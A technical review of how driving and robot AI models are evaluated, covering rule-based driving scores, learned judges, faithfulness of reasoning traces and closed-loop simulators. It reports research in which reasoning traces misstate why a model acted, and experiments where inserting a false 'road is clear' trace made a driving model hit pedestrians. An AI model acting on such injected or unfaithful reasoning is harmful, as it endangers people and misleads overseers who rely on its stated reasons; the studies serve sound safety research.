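Good driving requires more than safe gaps, so benchmarks usually combine several checks. A widely used combination is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) adapted for the second version of the NAVSIM test environment. A program plays the model's four-second trajectory forward on an overhead map and computes nine scores between 0 and 1.

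| Check | Possible scores | Role |
|---|---|---|
| No collision for which the car is at fault | 0, ½, 1 | Multiplied |
| Stays on the drivable area | 0, 1 | Multiplied |
| Drives in the correct direction | 0, ½, 1 | Multiplied |
| Obeys traffic lights | 0, 1 | Multiplied |
| Progress along the route | 0 to 1 | Averaged, weight 5 |
| Time to collision | 0, 1 | Averaged, weight 5 |
| Lane keeping | 0, 1 | Averaged, weight 2 |
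| Comfort (two checks) | 0, 1 | Averaged, weight 2 each |

If $s_m$ is the score for check $m$ and $w_m$ its weight, then:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \prod_{m \in \text{multiplied}} s_m \;\times\; \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{averaged}} w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in \text{averaged}} w_m}$$

Because the checks for serious violations are multiplied into the score, one failure can reduce it to zero. A trajectory that runs a red light scores zero however smooth it is. The other checks are combined in a weighted average, so a good result on one can make up for a poor result on another.

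| Trajectory | Multiplied part | Averaged part | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows for the pedestrian and makes 80% of the reference progress | 1 | 15/16 | 0.94 |
| Stands still for no reason | 1 | 11/16 | 0.69 |
| Makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision check | 1 | 11/16 | 0.69 |
| Passes roadworks partly in the oncoming lane | ½ | 14/16 | 0.44 |
| Runs a red light | 0 | 16/16 | 0.00 |

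The score penalises a needless stop as heavily as a close call. Weighting them equally may be a reasonable way to discourage timid driving, but it is a judgement about acceptable risk. A car that slows for a stationary pedestrian also scores slightly lower than one that ignores the pedestrian and makes full progress, because a person standing still triggers none of the safety checks.

### When good driving breaks a rule

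The fourth row of the table shows the main objection to fixed rules. A good driver would pass roadworks through the oncoming lane when it is clear, but this scores worse than standing still. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) scored trained human drivers under the rules and found that they averaged 0.90 on the NAVSIM test recordings. The drivers scored almost perfectly on avoiding collisions and staying in the drivable area, and lost the most points on lane keeping and progress, where they averaged 0.87.

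A car fails the lane-keeping rule if it is more than half a metre from the centre of the lane for over two seconds, even if it moved over to give a cyclist room. The progress score is the distance the car covers divided by the distance a rule-based planner would have covered, so a driver who slows for a reason the planner doesn't take into account loses points.

Cao and colleagues had already added a partial remedy, a filter that ignores a model's violation if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. A model that passes the roadworks as the human did is then not penalised, and some false violations caused by map errors are also removed. But the filter would also ignore the violation if a model copied a human who ran a red light. The researchers acknowledge that it may hide important failures because human driving is not always a gold standard. A model that makes a sensible exception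 where the human waited is still penalised.

Song and colleagues trained a VLM to choose the better of two trajectories. They built 5,730 pairs, each with the human's trajectory and an alternative. In some pairs, one trajectory stayed in its lane and the other made more progress. In the rest, the trajectories differed only in progress. On 1,166 test pairs, the trained model agreed with the human label 76.0% of the time, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 and 41.4% for EPDMS.

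EPDMS scored poorly against the 50% expected from random guessing, largely because of how the researchers chose the pairs. In the 503 pairs that differed only in progress, the alternative always made more progress, so EPDMS necessarily scored it higher. Its ranking was therefore correct only in the 199 pairs where the annotator preferred the alternative. These pairs show that more progress is often not better, but they don't measure how often EPDMS is wrong in ordinary driving.

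The trained model scored 76.0%. Always choosing the human's path would have scored 78.2%, because the annotator preferred that path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. The model was not told which path was the human's, so its score suggests that it learned something about context. But it changed its answer in 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths. One of the researchers labelled the whole test set, so there is no measure of how often other experts would agree with the labels.

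### Letting a model choose the rules

A VLM that compares two whole trajectories has to rely on its own spatial judgement, which is weak in these models. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a VLM to decide which rules apply in the scene, and programs to compute whether the trajectory follows them.

The VLM receives four moments from the front camera, each beside an overhead map with the trajectory drawn on it. For each of seven rules, it answers "useful" or "questionable". The prompt tells it not to judge whether the car broke the rule, only whether the rule is a sensible test here. These answers become gates $g_m$, equal to 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it does not:

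$$S = \prod_{m \in \text{multiplied}} \left(g_m s_m + 1 - g_m\right) \;\times\; \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{averaged}} g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in \text{averaged}} g_m w_m}$$

When a gate is 0, a multiplied rule contributes a factor of 1 and an averaged rule drops out of both sums. At the roadworks, the VLM would switch off lane keeping and driving direction. If the car passes every other check, its score rises from 0.44 to 1. The collision check still applies if the car hits a cone or an oncoming car. In a real clip of a car moving into the opposite lane to avoid a construction zone, the fixed rules penalised the driver heavily, while DriveJudge gave a score of 1.00.

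The researchers asked people whether 10,732 segments of human driving were reasonable in context, and cut the segments into 33,577 two-second clips. Annotators accepted a driver who crossed a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck, but not one who stayed in the oncoming lane too long. If people judged a clip reasonable but a rule gave it a low score, the researchers inferred that the rule did not apply. They first trained the VLM on these labels, then used GRPO to train it to choose between paired trajectories, with a reward when the resulting scores matched the human preference.

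The main test used 1,083 clips, of which annotators judged 23.3% unreasonable. The researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the percentage chance that a random reasonable clip scores higher than a random unreasonable one. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect score is 100. The second test used the pairs from Song and colleagues, excluding ambiguous ones, which left 862.

| Method | AUC on reasonable driving | Agreement with preferred trajectory |
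|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 57.67 | 56.50% |
| GPT-5.4 (first test), GPT-5 (second test) | 48.59 | 55.20% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56.61 | 55.45% |
| DriveCritic | – | 76.33% |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 78.90 | 82.83% |

Plain accuracy would be misleading here because calling every clip reasonable would be right 76.7% of the time. GPT-5.4, with a threshold of 0.7, also classified 76.7% of the clips correctly. DriveJudge reached 84.0% at its best threshold, about seven points higher. Both general models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

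In the preference test, choosing the path closest to the human's scored 70.5%. One path in each pair is the human's own, so this baseline always picks it. DriveJudge's 12-point lead over this baseline is better evidence that it takes context into account than its lead over the fixed rules.

### What the computed rules contribute

Sun, Xie and colleagues compared versions with and without the computed rules, using a model with two billion parameters.

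| Version | Without computed rules | With computed rules |
|---|---|---|
| VLM without extra training | 50.06 | 56.13 |
| VLM trained on the human labels | 68.67 | 77.95 |
| Simple image classifier trained on the human labels | 58.39 | 55.11 |

The rules added six points to the untrained VLM's AUC and nine to the trained one's, but did not help the simple classifier. The VLMs' gains support the idea that a program should do the measuring. Training on human labels added more, 19 to 22 points. The untrained VLM's choice of rules did slightly worse than applying every rule, which gave 57.67, so the model evidently has to learn to choose exceptions well.

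The comparison with EPDMS is less fair than the one within the table. The researchers picked clips in which human driving had scored badly on the rules, because these contain the interesting exceptions. EPDMS was therefore used to rank clips that already had low EPDMS scores, without the easy cases on which it would do well. The researchers also had to score human driving without Cao and colleagues' filter, which would have excused every violation by comparing the human driver with himself. The AUC of 57.67 thus measures how well fixed rules handle hard exceptions rather than driving in general.

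DriveJudge's seven rules cover collisions, time to collision, drivable area, driving direction, lane keeping, progress and comfort. None covers traffic lights, although one of the dataset's examples of unreasonable driving is a car going straight through a red light. No setting of the gates can make these rules detect that violation directly. Even with gates derived from the human verdicts, the score agreed with the annotators on only 93.8% of the clips, and omissions like this may explain some of the disagreements.

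A gate can also remove checks that are still needed. Once the VLM has switched off the direction rule because a truck blocks the lane, the program can no longer penalise a car for staying on the wrong side after passing the truck. The VLM could keep the rule on in that case, but it would then be judging the driving, which the design was meant to leave to the programs. Collision checks always matter according to the prompt, but the training labels switch off any rule that a reasonable clip fails, including those checks. Some of these failures will be false alarms from faulty object positions, but others may teach the model to ignore a real hazard that happened to cause no harm.

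Sun, Xie and colleagues applied DriveJudge to eight versions of recent planners, and all scored higher than under EPDMS. The best version's score rose from 0.865 to 0.924. They suggest that fixed rules underestimate modern planners. This may be true, but a method that can drop failed rules will also tend to raise the scores of good and bad planners alike. People would have to check the excused violations to find out how many should have been excused.

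All of these tests were open-loop, as the researchers acknowledge. They show that DriveJudge can grade a trajectory, but not that a car trained or steered by its grades would drive more safely. *Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic in closed loop. Its model plans a rough path, marks six kinds of risk (collision, speed, direction, pedestrian, stop sign and traffic light) as true or false, and then writes a correction and a new path. It successfully completed 73.3% of the routes in a simulator, compared with 67.3% for SimLingo, the best earlier camera-only model. This is evidence that criticism can improve driving, although a success rate doesn't show whether the model identified the right risks.

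### Robots among people

Indoors there are few written traffic rules, so a robot's safety depends mostly on distance and speed. The simplest measure is clearance, the smallest gap between the robot and anything else during a run. The review of criticality metrics gives a predictive version, the distance of closest encounter:

$$\text{DCE} = \min_{\tau \geq 0} \; d\big(p_1(t+\tau),\, p_2(t+\tau)\big)$$

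Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predicted positions of the robot and the other object, and $d$ is the distance between them. A robot that passes a child at two centimetres and one that passes at a metre have the same collision count but different clearances.

The clearance a robot needs depends on its speed, and the reasoning behind RSS applies here too. If a robot moves at 1 m/s towards a standing person, reacts in half a second and brakes at 1 m/s², it needs one metre to stop. If the person could move 50 centimetres towards it, as in the residential street, the robot should begin to stop at least 1.5 metres away. At half the speed, 0.9 metres would be enough.

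People may object to how close a robot comes even when it is too far away to hurt them. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Edward Hall described how Americans reserved roughly the nearest 1.2 metres for friends and family. A slow robot could therefore be able to stop safely from 0.9 metres away and still make someone uncomfortable. Physical safety and personal space need separate scores, because a robot that startles someone on a staircase can cause a fall without touching anyone.

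Personal space rules have exceptions, as lane keeping does. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, a robot cannot stay 1.2 metres away from someone it passes. It might wait in a doorway, pass slowly or ask the person to make room. The best choice depends on whether the person is standing still, carrying something or in a hurry. DriveJudge's division of work would suit this problem. A model could decide whether the usual distance applies, and a program could measure the distance and speed.

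A robot can also refuse an instruction or stop. Stopping is usually safer for a slow robot than for a car on a motorway, but a robot that halts in a doorway during a fire blocks the exit. A verbal refusal doesn't determine what the robot should physically do next, so an evaluation needs to score where the robot waits as well as the refusal. Following a bad priority can be just as dangerous, as when a model in Han and colleagues' fire test chose the documents over the exit.

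Recent benchmarks of hazard awareness separate noticing a danger from acting on it. *AgentSafe* (Ying and colleagues, 2025) found that embodied agents often recognise a hazard but fail to turn that knowledge into a safe plan. *HazardArena* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similarly that VLAs could perceive a hazard and still carry out a dangerous action. A delivery robot with this problem might correctly report a wet floor and then cross it at full speed. It would pass a test that only asked about the floor, so the test also has to record its route and speed.

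## Faithfulness: whether the stated reasons produce the action

A mismatch is easy to detect when a robot reports a wet floor and then crosses it at full speed. Agreement between words and motion is harder to interpret. A car may write that a pedestrian could step out and then slow slightly, but it might have slowed there regardless of what it wrote.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves the model's decisions and faithful if the trace reflects the process that selects the action.

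Training a model to write explanations can improve its driving even if the explanations aren't faithful. The training may teach the model to notice pedestrians, for example, while the part that plans the path still works directly from the images. The *nuReasoning* experiments point to this possibility, since training on explanations improved planning even in models that wrote no text while driving.

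A model's written reasoning can also change its path for the worse. In *Counterfactual VLA*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a driving model that writes a plan, sometimes reviews it, and then follows the revised version. When they forced the model to review every plan, the revised plans matched the human driver's behaviour less well, and the error of the best of six paths rose from 0.77 to 0.93 metres.

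### What a correct trace is evidence for

Suppose a car stops and its trace gives a red light as the reason. A passenger might conclude that the car will stop at the next red light. That conclusion assumes that the light is red and governs the car's lane, that the light caused the stop, and that a red light will have the same effect next time.

The spatial and causal checks in the earlier sections can test whether a model's stated reason is true and relevant. Faithfulness concerns whether that reason produced the action. For example, a model may stop the car at a red light and correctly cite the light in its trace. If it stopped only because the car ahead did, the trace doesn't show that it would stop at a red light on an empty road.

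An unfaithful trace is still some evidence of what the model will do. The text and the path come from the same images, and often from much of the same network. A model that correctly writes "red light" has detected the light somewhere in that network, so on ordinary roads the trace may predict the stop fairly well. It is least reliable in rare situations, where the model has had few chances to learn which words go with which actions. Foutter and colleagues expect faithfulness to matter most in those situations.

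A model's stated reasoning may determine its action in one scene and have no effect in the next, where a large vehicle dominates the view. Evidence of faithfulness therefore has to come from many scenes, including some in which the images and the text support different actions.

### A chain from image to trajectory

Foutter and colleagues turn the idea into a formal definition. In their driving model, the trace has three parts: a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification for the move ($z_2$) and a manoeuvre ($z_3$), such as "yield, keep lane". If $o$ is what the model observes and $a$ is the trajectory, a perfectly faithful model works like this:

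$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3)$$

Each part depends only on the one before it. The images affect the description, the description affects the justification, and so on, so the images don't affect the trajectory directly.

The test is to overwrite one part and see what follows. If someone replaces part $k$ with new text $z_k'$, the definition requires that:

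$$p(a \mid do(z_k = z_k'),\, o,\, z_{<k}) = \mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1:3} \sim p(\cdot \mid z_k')}\left[\,p(a \mid z_3)\,\right]$$

The trajectory now depends only on the new text and whatever the model writes after it. If the new manoeuvre is "turn right", the model should plan a right turn, even though the images still suggest staying in the lane. A model that passes this test is mechanistically faithful.

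No car should meet this definition exactly, because a model that planned from the words "turn right" alone wouldn't know where the kerb is. In real models, the trajectory component also receives the images, so a practical test is to change the text and check whether the path moves in the direction the new text describes.

### Five consistency checks

Foutter and colleagues consider interventions generally impractical as a direct training objective. They instead check whether the parts of an ordinary output are consistent with each other, which they call behavioural faithfulness. The examples in the table are variations on the junction scene.

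| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Images → description | The description includes a cyclist who isn't there |
| Description → justification | The description has an empty crosswalk, but the justification cites a pedestrian |
| Justification → manoeuvre | "Slow for the pedestrian" leads to "accelerate to overtake" |
| Manoeuvre → trajectory | "Yield" leads to a constant speed |
| Justification → trajectory | "Slow slightly" leads to a faster path, which still fits the vague manoeuvre "adapt speed" |

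A trace is fully consistent only if it passes all five checks. Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful model would always pass, given a perfect checker, so consistency is necessary for faithfulness. It isn't sufficient, because a model could choose its path directly from the images and write a matching explanation. For example, a car that slows at every crosswalk but gives a pedestrian as its reason would pass all five checks whenever a pedestrian was there.

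The proof also assumes that every step of a faithful chain follows sensibly from the one before. A model that brakes for a speed bump that exists only in its trace is acting on the trace, but it fails the check against the images. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports very similar behavior in Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1. On an empty simulated street, the model got stuck in all four trials while its traces described obstacles such as speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced the traces with instructions to accelerate, it completed the route every time. A model can therefore fail the check because its trace didn't affect its action, or because the trace did affect it but was false.

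### How Alpamayo-R1 learns to give causes

NVIDIA designed its Chain of Causation labels to prevent vague or invented reasons. For each clip, an annotator chooses at most one decision about speed and one about direction from a fixed list, which includes yielding, following a lead vehicle and shifting within the lane. The labelled moment usually falls half a second before the car reacts. Annotators identify causes from the two seconds before that moment, so an explanation can't cite an event that hadn't happened yet. They watch the next six seconds only afterwards, to establish what the driver did.

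People produce about a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 produce the rest under similar rules. When GPT-5 evaluated the traces, the structured ones scored more than twice as high on cause and effect as free-form ones. Its verdicts matched human ones 92% of the time.

The resulting model drove better than one trained on the same clips without reasons. In difficult scenes with route information, minADE₆ fell from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, and in NVIDIA's simulator the share of runs that left the road fell from 17% to 11%. These results concern functional reasoning. The comparison model neither learned from explanations nor wrote them, so the gain could come from learning from them or from writing them.

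Reinforcement learning was then used to strengthen the link between the model's stated reasoning and its path. *Alpamayo-R1* reports the effect of adding each reward to a model with half a billion parameters. A judge graded the reasoning traces from 0 to 5 against reference explanations, and a rule-based check tested whether each trace matched its path.

| Training | Reasoning grade | Trace matches path | ADE | Close encounters |
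|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good explanations made the explanations much better, but they agreed less with the path. The consistency reward fixed this disagreement and also reduced the path error. But a model can earn the same consistency reward whether its path starts to follow its text or its text becomes a better prediction of the path it would have taken anyway.

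Foutter and colleagues used 200 samples to compare the Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the explanation had changed and whether it fitted the scene, and the researchers separately compared the path errors. The sideways error fell most reliably when the explanation had improved, but it also often fell when the explanation was equally poor or had become worse.

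This weak link means that a better path can't be used as a sign of better reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the traces were unfaithful. "Yield to the pedestrian" fits many braking curves, and training can improve the curve without changing the sentence. The 200 samples were also split into six categories, which left few in some of them.

### A critic for the whole chain

Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio so that they could reward more than the last link. They collected 40,000 outputs, some with deliberately inserted contradictions, and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to label each of the five links as consistent or inconsistent. Four people labelled 100 traces as a check, and Gemini's labels matched the majority's in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

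Pinocchio is a four-billion-parameter VLM trained on those labels. On 250 new examples, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent cases) was 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It was best at judging whether the manoeuvre followed from the justification (0.94) and worst at judging whether the justification followed from the description (0.78).

The researchers then used GRPO to train copies of one driving model on about 100,000 scenes from the United States, each copy with a different reward. The table gives results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

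| Reward | ADE | All five links consistent | Images → description | Justification → trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 6.117 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Trajectory error only | 4.169 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Judge compares the trace with a reference | 4.282 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio and trajectory error | 4.324 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Training with Pinocchio raised full consistency by 18 points compared with training on the trajectory reward, but it also raised average displacement error (ADE) by about 4%. Its full consistency was only four points higher than that of the reference-based judge, which resembles NVIDIA's reward for reasoning. Compared with that judge, Pinocchio led to paths that fitted the text better but descriptions that fitted the images less well.

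These results are weaker because Gemini wrote the explanations from which the driving model first learned, labelled the data for Pinocchio, and judged the final outputs. A model trained to score well with a critic that imitates Gemini should also score well when Gemini is the judge, even where Gemini is wrong. The human check doesn't rule this out, because it covered traces from the critic's dataset, not those the model wrote after training.

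Another comparison model's reward was closer to the definition of mechanistic faithfulness because it was based on interventions with stored alternatives. The model reached 43.9% consistency, barely more than the model with the trajectory reward alone. Training may still have made its path depend more on its text, but a consistency score doesn't measure that. The experiments don't include interventions on the trained models' traces, so they don't establish which model is most faithful.

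### Sixty-six inserted hazards

Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles in the car's lane and falling cyclists to 66 German scenes. Gemini then judged whether the trace and the path each responded to the hazard, and whether they formed a coherent response together. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Trace responded | Path responded | Coherent response |
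|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Trained with the reference-based judge | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Trained on trajectory error only | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

In the main comparison, the model trained with Pinocchio scored 7.6% and Alpamayo-1.5 scored 4.6%, which Foutter and colleagues describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. The difference is five scenes against three (Alpamayo's percentages fit 65 scenes, not 66), and could easily be due to chance. The path responded in 21 scenes for the Pinocchio-trained model and 10 for Alpamayo, which is stronger evidence that the Pinocchio-trained model reacts to hazards, but not that its reasoning causes the reaction.

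If the trace and the path of the model trained with Pinocchio had responded to hazards independently, both would have responded in about four scenes by chance (12 × 21 / 66 = 3.8). The observed count of five is little evidence of a causal link, even though it includes only scenes where the trace also gave the hazard as the reason for the manoeuvre.

None of the models had been trained on AI-edited images, and the researchers treat the results as an indication of how robust the models' reasoning is, not of how well they drive. All the tests were open-loop, so they don't show whether any car would have avoided the hazard.

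### Overwriting the trace

A direct test changes the text and holds everything else constant. Chembu and colleagues did this in a single scene and found no effect on the path of any of four models. Nguyen and colleagues ran a larger version on three driving models in the CARLA simulator, and the results differed greatly between models.

Orion had the best agreement between words and motion, at 74% to 100% depending on the situation. The researchers took a trace in which Orion had braked and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road, which shortened the distance Orion planned to travel over three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The meaning of the text did not cause this effect, because the same words shuffled into nonsense shortened the distance by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 metres.

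Alpamayo-1.5's planned path matched its stated reasoning less often, partly because its traces still contained instructions to brake after the car had slowed to a crawl. But the path did shift in the direction the inserted text implied. False text about a pedestrian shortened the planned distance over two seconds by 0.35 metres, and false text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres, while an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These differences added up in closed loop, where the car given the false text about another car had travelled 20 metres less after 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. As a control, the researchers reinserted each model's own trace, which changed nothing in the open-loop tests.

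Ranking the two models by consistency would therefore have put them in the wrong order. Orion's words and path agreed because both depended on the same images.

The effects were three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo-1.5 received to align text and action. But Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Because both models learned from real roads, CARLA's artificial images probably give them weaker visual evidence than usual, which would exaggerate the influence of text. Weak visual evidence can't fully explain the conflict with Chembu and colleagues' findings, though, since the text didn't influence Alpamayo-1.5's path in their scene even when they hid the images.

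Text that influences the path can also cause harm. Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle on the simulated road and inserted text claiming that the road was clear. Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped without this text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane. A faithful model acts on the mistakes in its trace, so the accuracy of the trace matters more when the model is faithful.

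### Correcting the trace while driving

Neither kind of experiment above shows whether more accurate text would make a faithful model safer. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by steering the reasoning trace of Alpamayo-1.5 as the model wrote it. A separate model uses the images and the words so far to estimate the chance that the finished trace will be correct. When that chance is low, the separate model shifts the choice of the next word towards options more likely to lead to a correct trace. The driving model stays the same, so any change in its driving has to come through the text.

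The share of traces that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. The researchers then ran 888 closed-loop simulations based on recorded drives. In the 300 hardest, collisions fell from 46 (15.3%) to 32 (10.7%).

The "hardest" clips were those in which the original model strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. Almost any second attempt would look better on clips chosen for the model's worst runs. A control method that wrote four traces and kept the best had the same advantage and still collided in 15.3% of those clips, so the choice of clips probably doesn't explain the whole drop in collisions.

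Across the full set of clips, collisions fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not statistically significant. Judging by the counts, collisions on the 588 easier clips rose slightly, from 98 to 104. Correct reasoning seems to help on the harder clips, with no sign of a benefit elsewhere. Steering also takes 2.3 seconds per decision on a data-centre chip, far too slow for a moving car.

### Reviewing a plan before following it

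The model built by Peng and colleagues first writes a timed plan for the next 6.4 seconds, with separate entries for speed, steering and lane, such as "accelerate, straight, keep lane". It can then assess what would happen if it followed the plan, write a short critique, and revise the plan before producing a trajectory. Peng and colleagues call this counterfactual reasoning, although in Pearl's terms it is reasoning about interventions.

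To create training examples, the researchers ran an earlier version of the model on recorded drives and picked the scenes where its path was poor but improved when they supplied the correct plan. A larger model then wrote a critique explaining why the original plan was worse than the human driver's. The finished model learned from about 200,000 such examples. It reviewed its plan in only 8% to 22% of cases, mostly difficult ones.

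Compared with a model that produced only trajectories, the version without route information reduced minADE₆ from 0.928 to 0.765 metres (17.6%) and the collision rate from 2.44% to 1.94% (20.5%).

| Version, without route information | minADE₆ |
|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.928 m |
| Writes a plan first | 0.841 m |
| Writes a plan, with extra training on the selected scenes but no critiques | 0.791 m |
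| Trained on critiques but prevented from reviewing | 0.790 m |
| Reviews when it chooses to | 0.765 m |
| Reviews every time | 0.932 m |
| Receives the correct plan | 0.483 m |

Most of the gain came from planning in words and from practice on difficult scenes. Reviewing plans while driving accounts for only about 0.025 metres of the 0.163-metre gain. The model's average error across all six paths was slightly lower when it could not review its plans (1.49 metres against 1.56).

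The last row is an intervention on the trace, and it strongly suggests that the trajectory follows the plan. But the correct plan came from the human driver's actual path and included the timing of each manoeuvre, so it contained part of the answer. The intervention also tests only the step from plan to trajectory. Testing whether the critique's stated reason determined the revision would require replacing the critique with a different one. These results are open-loop and use NVIDIA's private data.

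### Robot arms and navigation

The most direct tests on robots use robotic arms. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) describes a policy that writes a reasoning trace before each short series of movements. The paper uses reinforcement learning that rewards completed tasks, with the aim of making the reasoning and the actions causally connected. The policy succeeded in 97% of runs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

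Karnik and colleagues applied their steering method to this policy on a harder version of the tasks. The share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69% to 90%, but task success stayed at 78% to 79%. Before steering, the fingers moved as the trace described in only 9.0% of the cases where it mentioned grasping or releasing. They moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. Some of that stillness may be reasonable, since an arm reaching for a cup may not need to close its fingers yet. In a separate set of 100 runs, the policy succeeded 86 times with its own traces, 90 times with gibberish and 91 times with no trace, differences small enough to be due to chance.

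*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect in the same policy. It used ten tasks that share one scene, so the camera image can't reveal which task the robot should do. Changing the object named in the instruction made success fall sharply. Giving the policy the trace it would have written for the correct instruction raised success by 47.8 percentage points, but left it 38.0 points below normal. When the instruction was correct, a trace that named the wrong objects lowered success by 20.8 points. Anyone able to edit the trace could therefore correct the robot or misdirect it.

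The two studies are compatible if the policy relies on text mainly for what it can't get from the image. The camera shows whether the gripper is empty, so a false sentence about that does little damage, but only language identifies which object the person wants. Some sentences in a trace may therefore be more faithful than others, and a single score for the whole model would hide this.

Another approach is to use the text to select the action. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a faithfulness gap between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions, and reduces this gap by generating several candidate actions and choosing one that matches the plan. The plan then influences the action even if the policy ignores it, which makes a wrong plan more dangerous, as with Alpamayo-1.5.

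In navigation, the evidence so far is more about whether written reasoning is useful than whether it produces the action. *LightNav-0* (2026) cites an earlier finding that reasoning helps most as an extra training signal, because writing a long explanation at every step is slow and can make control worse. Reasoning used in training would then help even if the robot wrote nothing while moving.

The arm experiments suggest first testing navigation claims that go beyond what the image shows. "The kitchen is probably through the left door" is such a claim, whereas "there is a door on the left" only repeats what the camera shows. Researchers could change "left" to "right" in the kitchen sentence, in a place where both doors are open and look alike, and record which door the robot takes. They would also need to reinsert the original sentence as a control, and to repeat the test with the doors'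 positions swapped in case the robot tends to go to one side whatever the sentence says.

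## Simulators: testing decisions that change what happens next

Testing which door a robot takes, or whether a car stops for a pedestrian who steps out, requires an environment that responds to the choice, because a recording shows only what happened after someone else's choice.

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s along the middle of a straight lane, and its model makes a decision every half-second, or every five metres. Each decision steers the car one degree too far to the left. In an open-loop test, every decision starts from the middle of the lane, so each one is 9 centimetres off after five metres and the errors don't accumulate. In a closed-loop test, every decision after the first starts with the car already off-centre and pointing left.

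| Decision | Heading error | Distance from the human path, closed loop | Error in an open-loop test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1° | 0.09 m | 0.09 m |
| 2 | 2° | 0.26 m | 0.09 m |
| 3 | 3° | 0.52 m | 0.09 m |
| 4 | 4° | 0.87 m | 0.09 m |
| 5 | 5° | 1.31 m | 0.09 m |

A car 1.8 metres wide has 85 centimetres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, so if it drifts, it crosses the line within two seconds. A good model would detect the drift and steer back. The recording can't show whether the model being tested would do this, because it has no image taken from half a metre to the left with the car pointing three degrees off course.

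*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports this pattern for UniAD, a well-known camera-based planner. In street scenes reconstructed from recordings, UniAD's open-loop error stayed small, but its closed-loop error grew much larger as it predicted further ahead. Planning more often did not necessarily close the gap.

Recorded traffic doesn't respond to the car either. If the model changes lanes just in front of another vehicle, that vehicle continues as it did in the recording, and the manoeuvre may pass as safe even though a real driver might have to brake hard or swerve. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, argue that replayed traffic therefore penalises aggressive driving too little. They add that it rewards timid driving too much, because keeping well away from other road users earns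 high safety scores but can leave a car stuck in traffic that reacts.

### What each test environment holds fixed

| Environment | Images | Other road users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA and Bench2Drive | Drawn by a game engine at every step | React to the car | Artificial appearance, limited range of objects and events |
| NAVSIM, first version | Real, from one moment | Follow the recording | The model plans only once |
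| NAVSIM, second version (pseudo-simulation) | Real, then rendered in advance from nearby positions | Vehicles react by a simple rule, pedestrians follow the recording | The model never drives continuously |
| AlpaSim | Rendered at every step from a reconstructed drive | Follow the recording in the 2026 challenge | Hard to go far from the recorded route |
| Video world model | Generated at every step | Can follow paths set in advance | A realistic video may have the wrong geometry |

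CARLA is an open-source simulator with streets, vehicles and pedestrians made by 3D artists. Bench2Drive, the most common closed-loop test built on it, has 220 short routes, each designed around one difficult event. CARLA's driving score combines how far the car gets with what it does wrong:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

Here $n$ is the number of routes, $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes, and $p_{ij}$ is the penalty factor for the car's $j$th infraction on that route. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that covers 90% of a route, hits a vehicle and runs a red light scores 90 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 37.8.

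The same formula gives a score of 50 both to a car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route and to one that drives faultlessly but gets stuck halfway. Researchers therefore also report the success rate, which counts only routes completed without any infraction.

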